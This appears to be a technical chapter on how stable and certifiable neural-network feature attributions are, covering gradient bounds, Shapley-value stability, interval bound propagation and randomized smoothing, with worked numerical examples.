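Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone can edit an image to produce an explanation of their choice. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, using another image's explanation as the target. For instance, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. The network kept every edited image in the same class, and the median change in its outputs was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.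 Researchers have also altered models to make their explanations misleading.

### Bounds for gradients

The same paper proves a limit on how far such an edit can move a gradient explanation. An edit that leaves the output unchanged moves the input along a surface of equal output. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so its direction can turn only as fast as the surface bends. For a softplus network, the explanation changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the weights and on how small the gradient becomes nearby. This bound can be large even for two almost identical images, because they can be far apart along a sharply curved surface. For a ReLU network, β is infinite, so the bound is too.

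Dombrowski and colleagues therefore recommend computing the explanation from a copy of the network with softplus units, while the original network still makes the decision. In their experiments, which don't establish a guarantee, editing inputs to push these smoothed explanations toward a target produced a much weaker match. The copy also computes a different function from the original network. In the couple's case, a copy with β = 10 gives a score of 3.06 instead of 3.00.

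The difference can be much larger in a deep network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the ReLUs of a trained image classifier with smoother units, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level on a ten-class dataset. Its explanations were nevertheless the most stable of any they measured.

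A second theorem covers edits that change the output. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the gradient changes by at most the largest Hessian norm times the length of the edit. For a fully connected network, they bound that norm by multiplying together the sizes of the layers, where a layer's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Some layers enter the product squared. With three softplus layers, the bound is

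(β/4) × (a²bc + a²b²c + a²b²c²),

where a, b and c are the sizes of the first, second and third layers.

If each layer has size 10 and β is 10, this comes to about 2.8 million, so by this bound an edit of length 0.1 could change the gradient by up to 280,000. But the same layer sizes limit the gradient's own length to 1,000, so no two gradients of this network can differ by more than 2,000. The theorem's bound is correct but too loose to be useful here. Reducing the layer sizes would tighten it, since halving every layer's size divides the largest term by 64.

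Integrated gradients average the gradient over a path, but the scores can still change sharply. With a reference of zero, the couple's scores go from (3.00, 0) to (0, 3.01), because the partner who earns more at the end of each path also earns more at every point along it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) weakens the link between the scores and the gradient. At each step along the path, the method divides the change in output among the features in shares that depend on the squared gradients, and a setting called the temperature makes those shares more equal.

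Myana and colleagues prove an upper bound on the part of the instability caused by shifting shares, and this bound is inversely proportional to the temperature. Across eleven image networks, their maps were on average about 47 times more stable than those of the next-best method. But the bound omits terms that are negligible only for very small edits, and it needs two Lipschitz constants, one for the model and one for its gradient. A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. They call these constants "generally intractable" for deep networks, so they chose the temperature by experiment. At very high temperatures every pixel gets an equal share, which again gives an explanation that never changes.

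### Removing features instead of measuring slopes

Other attribution methods remove features and measure how the prediction changes. Lin and colleagues analyse these removal-based methods in two parts: how a method removes features, and how it turns the resulting predictions into scores.

Most models need a value for every feature, so removing one means filling it in. To remove an applicant's income, a method can:

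- insert a fixed reference value, such as zero or the average income (baseline removal);
- average the model's predictions over incomes drawn from all applicants (marginal removal);
- average over the incomes that are likely given the applicant's other features (conditional removal).

The marginal and conditional versions agree in general only when the features are independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

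Suppose a model gives an applicant a 10% chance of approval. The chance is 40% with income removed, 30% with credit history removed, and 50% with both removed. Leave-one-out compares the full prediction with the prediction after removing one feature, so income scores −30 points and credit history −20. The Shapley value averages this score with the feature's effect when the other feature is missing. Without credit history, income lowers the chance from 50% to 30%, so its Shapley value is the average of −30 and −20, or −25. For credit history, the average of −20 and −10 is −15. The two Shapley values add up to −40, the total drop from 50% to 10%.

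The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all sets of the other features, giving each set size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight. The two values are equal when there are only two features.

#### When the input changes

The proof for input changes starts with one prediction made from a partial set of features. Under baseline or marginal removal, the method fills in the missing features with the same values before and after the change. The two completed inputs differ only in the features that remain, so the prediction moves by at most L times the distance between the original and changed inputs, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. Averaging over fill-in values cannot increase this bound.

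Under conditional removal, editing the remaining features also changes which fill-ins are likely. If someone's recorded job changes, the method draws incomes typical of the new job. Lin and colleagues account for this by adding a term, 2BM, where B is the largest magnitude a prediction can have and M measures how quickly the distribution of fill-ins changes as the remaining features change. M is zero when the features are independent. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives M ≈ 1.5, so a model with L = 1 and B = 1 has a factor of about 4 instead of 1. The factor grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

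The last step turns predictions into scores. Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of predictions in which the weights on sets containing the feature add up to 1 and the others to −1. If no prediction moves by more than ε, no score moves by more than 2ε. With d scores, the straight-line distance between the old and new explanations is at most 2√d × ε. The same holds for Banzhaf values and leave-one-out. Altogether,

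change in explanation ≤ (L or L + 2BM) × 2√d × length of the edit.

For the couple, removing an income by setting it to zero gives Shapley values of 1.505 and 1.495. After the $200 correction they are 1.500 and 1.510, a distance of 0.016. The model has L = 1, so the theorem bounds the distance by 0.057. The gradient jumped from (1, 0) to (0, 1) after the same correction. The main advantage of removal for proving stability is that it requires only the model's outputs to change gradually, while a gradient explanation also requires the slope to do so.

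#### When the model changes

The second theorem, applied to shifted heartbeats in the previous section, covers a change of model with the input held fixed. If the two models' predictions differ by at most ε, their explanations differ by at most 2√d × ε. Adding the bounds from the two theorems covers an edit to the input and an update to the model at once.

| How features are removed | Factor for a change of input | Where the models' predictions must be close |
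|---|---|---|
| Baseline | L | On every conceivable input |
| Marginal | L | On every conceivable input |
| Conditional | L + 2BM | On realistic inputs |

Conditional removal does better here because its fill-ins fit the rest of the application, so the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs has no effect, as the previous section explained. It does worse above for the same reason, since keeping that fit means the fill-ins have to change with every edit.

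Lin and colleagues also cover the cases in between. Suppose two models differ by at most 0.01 on realistic applications, and 90% of a method's filled-in applications are realistic. With B = 1, the bound on the difference in a partial prediction is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.21. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% of unrealistic applications, which a bank would miss if it only checked that the models agree closely on its past applicants.

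### A bound of 5.6

The theorem for input changes looks much weaker on images. A handwritten digit in the usual test data has 784 pixels, so 2√d is 56. An edit that changes every pixel by a little less than one of 255 brightness steps has length 0.1. For a model with L = 1 whose output is a probability, the bound for this edit is 56 × 0.1 = 5.6.

The model's output can only range from 0 to 1. Suppose the first explanation gave one pixel a score of 1 and every other pixel 0, and the second did the same for a different pixel. The distance between them would be about 1.4, so a guarantee of 5.6 does not rule out even this complete replacement. The guarantee would rule it out only if the edit were shorter than 0.025, or under a quarter of a brightness step per pixel. This calculation also assumes L = 1, and if the provable value is 10, the permitted edit is ten times smaller again.

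Lin and colleagues say the bound is this loose because it relies on global properties. L is the steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs that look nothing like a digit, and the bound applies it to every edit. They checked the theorem on a four-feature logistic regression, where they could calculate L exactly. The bound held but was visibly larger than the largest changes they found. For conditional removal with two perfectly correlated features, the bound was infinite, although the measured changes were modest.

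A sharper general theorem might not fix this. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that a Lipschitz bound on explanation change is exact for a simple model with one input and a constant slope, so no bound that uses only Lipschitz constants can be smaller for every model. Improving on it requires further assumptions, for example about curvature.

Some of the slack, though, comes from the proof and can be removed. Lin and colleagues give a second inequality, based on the sum of the squared changes in all 2^d partial predictions. For Banzhaf values, the bound is the square root of that sum times 2/2^(d/2). If each prediction moves by at most ε, the square root is at most 2^(d/2) × ε, so the bound is at most 2ε for any number of features. The digit's bound falls from 5.6 to 0.2, which would be informative. This does not work for Shapley values, because their factor in the second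 inequality is much larger. However, Banzhaf values need not add up to the total change in the prediction, and with 784 pixels software has to estimate them from a sample, which adds error.

Grouping features also helps. In their experiments on digits, Lin and colleagues scored 49 square patches instead of 784 pixels. With 49 scores, 2√d is 14 and the bound is 1.4, which is about the distance between two explanations that each credit only one patch, when the two patches are different.

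For a credit model with few features, limits on individual scores may be more useful than a limit on the total distance. Suppose a model has 20 features and L = 0.5, and an edit has length 0.1. No partial prediction changes by more than 0.05, so no score changes by more than 0.1. If income's score leads the next feature's by more than 0.2, income is therefore guaranteed to remain the top feature, whereas the total bound of 0.45 is too loose to guarantee this.

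Many credit models, however, consist of decision trees. A tree's output jumps at every threshold, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem for input changes therefore gives no guarantee, although the one for model changes still applies. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) shows that each Shapley value of a decision tree or random forest is a linear combination of the values at the leaves, the tree's end points. It uses a statistical model of imprecise probabilities to give each feature a range instead of a single score.

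Changing the measure of distance can also make a bound informative. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) concerns explanations that credit training examples, not features. In deep networks, the internal features vary far more in some directions than in others, which inflates the ordinary Lipschitz constant until the bound is vacuous. Measuring distance relative to how much the features vary in each direction removes the inflation and gives a bound with an explicit formula. As in the opening section, the guarantee's usefulness then depends on whether that distance matters to anyone.

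### Training smoother models

Both families of bounds shrink when the weights do, which suggests training the network with weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights. The product of the layer sizes is an upper limit on L, so stronger decay should make removal-based explanations more stable.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 4,898 white wines with 11 measured properties, and on three sets of images. They trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, made random edits of several sizes and recorded how far the attributions moved. On the wines and the images of digits, more decay led to smaller changes in the Shapley values for every removal method they tried. Accuracy hardly changed on three of the four datasets, but strong decay made a larger network less accurate on the fourth.

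For gradient-based methods, Dombrowski and colleagues combined weight decay with softplus units and a direct penalty on the Hessian during training. They added random noise to 10,000 small photographs and measured the correlation between the attribution maps from before and after the noise was added. The combination raised this correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients, from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients, and from 0.78 to 0.94 for Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation's high initial correlation is poor evidence in its favour, because its maps changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

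Both papers prove their theorems, but they measure the improvement as an average over random edits. The theory explains why smaller weights should help, but it doesn't certify that any particular explanation will stay stable. Certified training, covered in the next section, tries to close this gap by bounding the explanation during training.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect with almost no extra computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained image classifiers with unusually large learning rates, close to the point at which training breaks down. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Large steps tend to move the model out of sharply curved regions of the loss, the error that training minimises, and into flatter ones. Flatness with respect to the weights is linked to flatness with respect to the input.

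To measure sensitivity, they searched for the small edit that most changed the direction of each attribution. A score of 0 means no change, and about 1.4 means the attributions before and after the edit have nothing in common. For plain gradients in ResNet-50, a standard image network, the average fell from 0.61 to 0.10, while accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Training with an explicit penalty on the input gradient achieved 0.11 but took about four times as long. In a vision transformer, the average fell from 0.11 to 0.07, with a lower learning rate for the final layer to prevent training from failing. These scores are not certificates because the search, like the sampled tests in the opening section, can miss the worst edit.

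Their supporting theorem shows that a larger learning rate does not increase input curvature near the end of training, on average over the randomness of training. It assumes that the loss is smooth and that a certain ratio of signal to sensitivity within the network does not fall as the learning rate rises. The result describes an average trend, so it does not rank any two particular networks. It also gives no number that an auditor could compare with a threshold.

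The benefit often does not extend to explanations read directly from a transformer's attention. An attention layer weights how much each part of the input draws on every other part, and the softmax function makes these weights add up to 1. Large learning rates let the layer concentrate its weight on fewer parts, which lets the weights shift further. If the weights on two image patches must each stay between 0.4 and 0.6, they can shift by at most 0.28 in Euclidean distance. If one patch can receive all the weight, they can shift by 1.4. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a general version of this, which concerns the maps a layer could produce, not how far a small edit would move them. In their experiments, methods that stabilized gradient explanations often did not help attention maps and sometimes made them less stable.

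Replacing softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1 restored the benefit, but only with a suitable activation function. The replacement also rules out reusing the parameters of existing pretrained transformers, so a hospital or bank that builds on one would have to retrain its model from scratch.

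## Certifying gradient explanations with intervals

The bounds in the previous section are loose partly because they allow for the steepest slope or sharpest bend that a network has anywhere. Wicker and colleagues look only at a small region around one input and one set of weights. Their method starts with a range for every feature and every weight, and calculates a range for every entry of the gradient. No input or model within the starting ranges can produce a gradient outside the calculated ranges.

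### Input-robust and model-robust explanations

Let T be a box of inputs around x, as in the opening section. As the input moves around T, each entry of the gradient varies between a lowest and a highest value. The explanation is input-robust with tolerances δᵢ if, for every feature i,

(max over x′ in T of gᵢ(θ, x′)) − (min over x′ in T of gᵢ(θ, x′)) ≤ δᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for feature i and θ stands for the weights. A model-robust explanation satisfies the same inequality when the input stays fixed and the weights vary over a box M. Each feature has its own tolerance, so an auditor could be stricter about gender than about loan duration.

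The ranges form a box that contains every reachable gradient and usually some unreachable ones. For the couple in the previous section, whose gradient jumped from (1, 0) to (0, 1), each entry ranges from 0 to 1. The box therefore includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), which that model never produces. A certificate has to hold for these unreachable gradients too, so it is harder to obtain, but it is still valid.

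### From ranges of inputs to ranges of gradients

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes each unit's value, from input to output, and the backward pass multiplies slopes and weights, from output to input. Wicker and colleagues run both passes with intervals in place of numbers. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends.

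For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(2x − 1), with x between 0.9 and 1.1, the forward pass gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1 for the first unit's input, x − 1, and 0.8 to 1.2 for the second unit's input, 2x − 1. The second unit is always on, so its slope is 1. The first unit can be on or off, so its slope can be 1 or 0, and the method records the interval [0, 1]. Verification researchers call a ReLU like this unstable.

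The backward pass multiplies each unit's slope by its incoming and outgoing weights. The first unit contributes between 0 and 1 to the gradient and the second contributes exactly 2, so the gradient lies in [2, 3]. These bounds are exact, because the true gradient is 2 below x = 1 and 3 above it.

Now let every weight vary by 10% as well, but keep the biases (the two constants of −1) fixed. The weights from the two units to the output don't appear in the formula because they are both 1, but they can now also range from 0.9 to 1.1.

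| | Only the input varies | Input and weights vary |
|---|---|---|
| First unit's input | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.19 to 0.21 |
| First unit's contribution to the gradient | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.21 |
| Second unit's input | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.62 to 1.42 |
| Second unit's contribution to the gradient | 2 | 1.62 to 2.42 |
| Gradient | 2 to 3 | 1.62 to 3.63 |

For most multiplications, Wicker and colleagues use a shortcut that describes each interval by its centre and radius. If the weights are fixed, the centre passes through a layer like an ordinary input, while the radius is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out this version, which is standard for certifying predictions. The backward pass needs a more general rule, because the slopes and the signal they multiply can both vary. If two intervals have centres a and b and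 radii r and s, every product lies within

ab ± (|a|s + r|b| + rs).

For [0.9, 1.1] times [1.8, 2.2], the formula gives 2 ± 0.42, or [1.58, 2.42], although the smallest possible product is 1.62. Wicker and colleagues accept this looser bound because training software handles the formula more easily than it compares the four products of the intervals' endpoints. They suggest comparing the products when computing the certificate after training.

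### From the box to a certificate

To show that no allowed change can bring the explanation close enough to a chosen target, the method finds the point in the box nearest to the target. For each feature, this point takes the target's value if that value lies within the feature's range, and the closer end of the range otherwise. If this point is too far from the target, so is every explanation that an allowed change could produce.

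An auditor may instead want to rule out any large change. The method then takes the end of each range that is farther from the original gradient. If the resulting explanation is close enough to the original, every reachable explanation is too.

In the small network, suppose x is 0.95, where the gradient is 2, and the attacker's target is 5. Let two explanations count as similar if their squared difference is at most 2. When only the input varies, the reachable gradient closest to the target is 3, a squared difference of 4, so the targeted attack is impossible. The reachable gradient farthest from the original is also 3, a squared difference of 1, so the method rules out any large change too. When the weights vary as well, the gradient can reach 3.63. Its squared difference is about 1.9 from the target and about 2.7 from the original, so both certificates fail. Both failures are correct, because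 an attacker who sets the input and weights to their upper limits does get 3.63.

With many features, Wicker and colleagues average the squared differences. They also bound cosine similarity by bounding the numerator and denominator separately. This makes the bound looser, because there may be no single explanation for which both take their worst values. We can also use the box to prove directly that the top feature stays the same, as with the limits on individual scores in the previous section.

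A targeted certificate guarantees much less than an untargeted one because it rules out only one unwanted explanation. The original explanation could still change into any other. Most of the experiments below concern targeted certificates.

### Why the intervals can be too wide

Consider a network with two identical units, each computing ReLU(x − 1), whose output weights are 1 and −1. The units cancel, so the output and the gradient are zero everywhere. But for x between 0.9 and 1.1, the method bounds the first unit's contribution to the gradient by [0, 1] and the second's by [−1, 0]. Adding these gives [−1, 1], because the calculation ignores the fact that the two units always switch on together.

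A smaller perturbation set doesn't narrow the interval as long as it contains the kink. If x can vary only between 0.9999 and 1.0001, the interval is still [−1, 1]. In a deep network, each layer can add errors of this kind and multiply those from the layers after it. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) measured the width of these intervals for pixels that should not affect the prediction. The average was about 6,700 for a skin-image classifier trained in the ordinary way.

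### Training networks to have narrow ranges

Since the method's calculations are differentiable, a network can learn to have narrow ranges. Wicker and colleagues minimise

prediction loss + α × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ),

where the δᵢ are now the calculated widths and α sets the strength of the penalty. During training, each input and weight has its own interval, and the researcher chooses both sizes.

In the first example, the range [2, 3] adds a penalty of α × 1. Training could halve the first unit's output weight, which would narrow the range to [2, 2.5]. It could also move the kink out of the interval by changing x − 1 to x − 1.2. The first unit would then be off for every x between 0.9 and 1.1, so the gradient would always be 2. Both changes make the function straighter over the interval. For a fixed set of weights, the penalty can only be zero if the gradient is constant throughout T, which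 makes the function linear there. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, strengthening the penalty gradually turned a curved boundary between the classes into a straight line.

Allowing the weights to vary also creates pressure to make them smaller. Even the straight line f(x) = 2x has a gradient range of [1.8, 2.2] when its weight can change by 10%, and only a smaller weight would narrow that range.

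Narrower ranges don't always mean a more stable explanation. Dividing a model's output by ten makes every range ten times narrower without changing the order of the features. The penalty also counts a width of 2 for the cancelling pair of units, although their gradient never changes, so training discourages structures for which interval bounds are loose. Part of any rise in certified explanations probably comes from networks being easier to verify rather than explanations being more stable.

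### What the experiments found

#### Credit and income data

Wicker and colleagues tested networks on two financial datasets: Adult, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit, used to predict whether someone's credit rating is good or bad. An attack succeeded if it moved gender into the five most important features, which would make a model appear to rely on it. On Adult, attacks succeeded against networks trained normally and those trained with a simple penalty on the gradient's size. The German Credit networks were harder to attack. On both datasets, only the networks trained with interval penalties received certificates, and their accuracy did not fall.

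In a second experiment, Wicker and colleagues tested whether the explanations could reveal real bias. They gave favourable labels to a fraction of the majority group and unfavourable labels to the same fraction of the minority group, then trained networks on the altered data. The sensitive feature's share of the gradient's total magnitude was much higher in networks trained with interval penalties. They attribute this to local linearity, which may make the gradient a better guide to the model's behaviour. But each training method produces a different network, so some of the difference could also arise because the networks trained with these penalties relied on the feature more. Wicker and colleagues advise using the method to supplement a full fairness evaluation.

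#### Handwritten digits

The MNIST experiments used twenty target explanations, each with all its importance in a five-by-five square near a corner of the image. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points for every 0.01 added to the training radius, measured on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, 0.01 is about two and a half levels.

For fully connected networks, they could certify that no image, however different from the original, would produce one of the corner explanations. This suggests that the gradient varies little across the whole input space. If so, the network is close to linear, and its explanations for different digits may be too similar to be informative.

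They also measured the width of the box relative to the length of the gradient, and set the threshold at 2 after looking at examples. This threshold is lenient, since replacing every score with zero would change the explanation by only 1 on the same scale.

#### Medical images

The medical experiments used small images of skin conditions (DermaMNIST) and chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia (PneumoniaMNIST). Wicker and colleagues trained the networks with a radius of 0.01 for pixels and 1% for weights, then tested them with radii of 0.025 and 2.5%. Training with interval penalties reduced accuracy by 5% on the skin images and 3% on the X-rays. On a third set, images of blood cells, the share of inputs with a certified explanation rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell by 20%. Wicker and colleagues say better training settings might reduce this loss.

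On the X-rays, ordinary training produced a network whose explanations mostly withstood attack, but the method could not certify them. A missing certificate is only weak evidence of instability, and here the intervals may have been too wide. Over 100 test images, the average interval width was 10.2 after ordinary training. Certified training for predictions, whose objective does not include the gradient, reduced the average to 0.026, and the interval penalty on gradients reduced it by roughly another factor of 100.

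Wicker and colleagues tested smaller edits, with a radius of 0.0125 on digits and 0.02 on X-rays. At these radii, training with a penalty on the gradient's size at randomly perturbed inputs also produced some certificates, but considerably fewer than training with the interval penalty.

### What falls outside the guarantee

The certificate for weights covers changes of up to 2.5%, and Wicker and colleagues note that some model outside that range will always have a corrupted explanation. Retraining can move weights much further than that. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) makes the same point about counterfactuals with guarantees over small weight intervals. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) develops this interval approach.

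The method also requires the model's layers to be fully connected or convolutional, which excludes pooling and batch normalisation, two common components of image networks. Each activation function must always rise, always fall, or have a limited number of turning points, so that the method can split it into rising and falling pieces. A gradient certificate would be worthless for decision trees, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

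Even for a suitable network, the certificate covers only the gradient explanation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) contrasts this approach, which computes an explanation and then checks its stability, with methods that use a verifier to find the explanation. A stable gradient can still omit features that the prediction needs. For example, a unit that has reached its maximum output has zero slope, even though removing its input would change the decision.

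### Larger networks and tighter bounds

Wicker and colleagues certified networks with up to about half a million weights, but reported that the intervals became too wide to be useful on large image networks such as VGG16. Ghitu and colleagues have since trained much larger networks with the same gradient intervals. They wanted to stop networks from relying on irrelevant features, such as the solution around a plant sample under a microscope, so they penalised the largest gradient that the irrelevant pixels could have after any small change to those pixels.

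The plant network had about 178 million weights, almost all of them in one layer. Its accuracy on the group of images it handled worst rose to 82%, compared with 76% for the best earlier method. The average range for irrelevant pixels narrowed from about 4,000 to 89, which is probably still too wide to certify an explanation. The experiments also included ResNet-18, a standard image network, and BERT, a language model, but their training used sampling or attacks instead of intervals, and those methods give no guarantee.

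Ghitu and colleagues suggest replacing intervals with tighter bounds from the tools that certify predictions. Researchers who study Lipschitz constants have already done this for gradients. *RecurJac* (2018) bounds each entry of a network's gradient, working layer by layer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced RecurJac's intervals with sloping linear bounds in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*.

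For example, suppose a signal s between −1.5 and 1.5 travels backwards into an unstable ReLU, which multiplies it by something between 0 and 1. With intervals, we know only that the result is between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues bound it between (s − 1.5)/2 and (s + 1.5)/2. If s is 0.5, the result must lie between −0.5 and 1, a range half as wide as the interval.

The gain grows with the size of the network. On a six-layer network for small photographs, the upper limit on the gradient's size averaged 714,189 with RecurJac's intervals and 25,096 with the lines. Neither figure is a limit on how far the gradient can move. An auditor could use the same bounds to build the box for an explanation, but that box would be far too large even with the lines.

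An auditor can also tighten a bound by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately, a technique called branch and bound. For the cancelling units, the auditor could split the range of x at 1. On each side, both units have the same known slope, so the interval shrinks from [−1, 1] to zero. Sloping lines alone could not achieve this, because the slope they have to enclose jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink. On a small network for digits, Shi and colleagues used branching to reduce their average bound from 688 to 397, which took about 50 seconds per image.

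They also used their bounds to prove the direction of a feature's effect, which is close to an explanation. For each of 100 people in the Adult data, they varied one feature over its whole range, kept the others fixed, and checked whether its gradient stayed positive. For 98 people, they proved that working more hours always raised the model's score for high income. They proved the same about age for 40 people, compared with 32 using RecurJac. These certificates give only the direction of the effect, but they cover a far wider range of inputs than the certificates for small edits.

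Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, build directly on the work of Wicker and colleagues. They bound each entry of the gradient by linear functions of the input, and divide the input space into smaller regions wherever the bounds are too loose. For products, they use a simple inequality. If a and b are at least a₀ and b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, so

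ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side has no product of two unknowns, so it can be combined with the other linear bounds. Vertovec and colleagues use the method to verify controllers that keep vehicles and robots in safe states, but the gradient bounds are not specific to control.

Branching can become very slow because each unstable unit can double the number of cases. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that this makes complete verification infeasible for larger networks. *ExLipBaB* (2026) took about six minutes to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a network with fewer than 50 hidden units over the whole input space, and five seconds over a small box. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes how the strongest tools for verifying outputs combine branching with linear bounds optimised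 for each problem. Applying these tools to explanations would also require bounds for the backward pass.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied bound propagation to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They certified which words some parts of the model attend to when its internal representation of the text changes slightly, but they did not bound gradients. Their bounds for the first layer are fully mathematical. For deeper layers, they estimate one error term from samples and double it for safety, so those results are proofs only if the doubled estimate is an upper limit on the error.

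## Certifying attribution maps by adding random noise

Bound propagation has to follow every unit of a network, so its ranges tend to widen with depth. Randomised smoothing ignores the network's internals and runs a procedure on many noisy copies of an input. It takes a vote among the answers and uses the size of the majority to prove that no small edit to the input can change the winner. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses and applied it to predictions on ImageNet, a large photograph collection for which no other kind of certificate was then feasible. An attribution method also returns an answer for each input, so the same argument works for explanations.

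### From a vote to a radius

In the earlier example, a model scores a couple by the higher of their two incomes, and the gradient gives all the credit to the higher earner. Suppose they earn 3.5 and 2.5, in tens of thousands of dollars. We add normally distributed noise to each income, with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 ($2,500), and record which partner the gradient credits. The first partner wins in a share p of the noisy copies, here 99.8%. The certified radius is

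R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below. In this case it is 2.83, so R is 0.71. That is exactly right, because the credit switches when the incomes are equal, and the shortest edit that makes them equal moves each by 0.5, a straight-line distance of 0.71. For the couple earning 3.00 and 2.99, the first partner wins only 51% of the votes and the radius is 0.007, or about $70. The $200 correction that switched the credit lies outside it.

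The formula holds for any procedure because it assumes the worst about where the opposing votes come from. An edit moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The most damaging arrangement has all the opposing votes beyond a flat boundary that the edit approaches head-on. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud, so an edit of length δ reduces the winner's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

which reaches one half when δ equals R. Flat boundaries do occur, as in the couple's model, so nobody who knows only p can certify a larger radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the certificate as a function of p alone, which is why it applies to any classifier without modification.

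For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so the software estimates it from a sample. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower confidence limit on p is about 0.775, with a 0.1% chance of error. With σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.19, compared with 0.32 if p were known to be 0.9. If the lower limit is below one half, the method abstains. The certified radius grows slowly with more samples, from 1.5σ for a unanimous vote of 100 copies to 3.8σ for a unanimous vote of 100,000.

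More noise also increases the radius, but it degrades the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, and accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

### Overlap among the top pixels

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, applied smoothing to explanations. They started from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image to make the maps look cleaner. They wanted to prove how many of the K highest-scoring pixels would stay in the top K after the image was edited.

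If every score lies between 0 and 1, its average over the noise obeys the same formula as a share of votes. An edit can lower one pixel's average while raising another's, so the shift counts twice. After an edit of length ρ, a pixel with average z is still ahead of every pixel whose original average was at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ).

With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel at 0.60 stays ahead of any pixel below 0.48.

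For example, suppose K = 10 and the 8th pixel provably stays ahead of the 12th and everything below it. Then the original and new top ten must overlap in at least eight pixels. If they shared fewer, at least three new pixels would have entered the top ten, and one of them must originally have ranked 13th or lower. But the original top eight all stay ahead of that pixel, so they would be in the new top ten too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than eight remained.

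On ordinary SmoothGrad maps, the theorem guaranteed almost nothing. With 50 noisy copies, the number SmoothGrad's inventors suggested, the allowance for sampling error was 0.395, so two pixels' scores had to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1 to count towards the guarantee. Using 8,192 copies cut the allowance to 0.031, but the theorem still guaranteed very little. Capping the largest 1% of values was enough to produce useful guarantees, so the problem was probably that a few very large gradients squeeze all the other scores towards zero.

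Levine and colleagues' main solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, sets the top-ranked pixels in each noisy map to one and the rest to zero. Each pixel's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranked in the top group. The method also guarantees that, with enough samples and an edit whose length is much less than σ, any single pixel whose median rank is in the top K/2 stays in the top K.

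They computed these certificates for 64 ImageNet images and edits of length 0.03. Attacks on smaller images suggested that the bound was loose for larger edits. In a separate test on handwritten digits, training a network to withstand attacks on its predictions barely protected its explanations. The overlap after an attack on the explanation was 58.5%, compared with 57.3% after ordinary training.

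### Similarity of the whole map

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, tried to bound the cosine similarity between whole maps. They average an attribution over random points in a ball of radius r around the image. An edit moves the ball, but points that lie in both the old and the new ball contribute equally to both averages. The change in the average therefore comes only from the points outside the overlap. If no single map is longer than M, the average moves by at most

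a = M × (volume in exactly one ball) / (volume of one ball).

Wang and Kong conclude from this that the cosine similarity is at least H/√(H² + a²), where H is the length of the averaged map.

For edits of length 0.5 and an ordinary digit network, the formula guarantees a similarity between 0.30 and 0.51, depending on r. For a network trained to have stable attributions, the guarantee reaches 0.64. On ImageNet, the values are 0.26 to 0.30. Even if these guarantees hold, they are weak, since a similarity of 0.30 allows an angle of more than 70 degrees between the original and changed maps.

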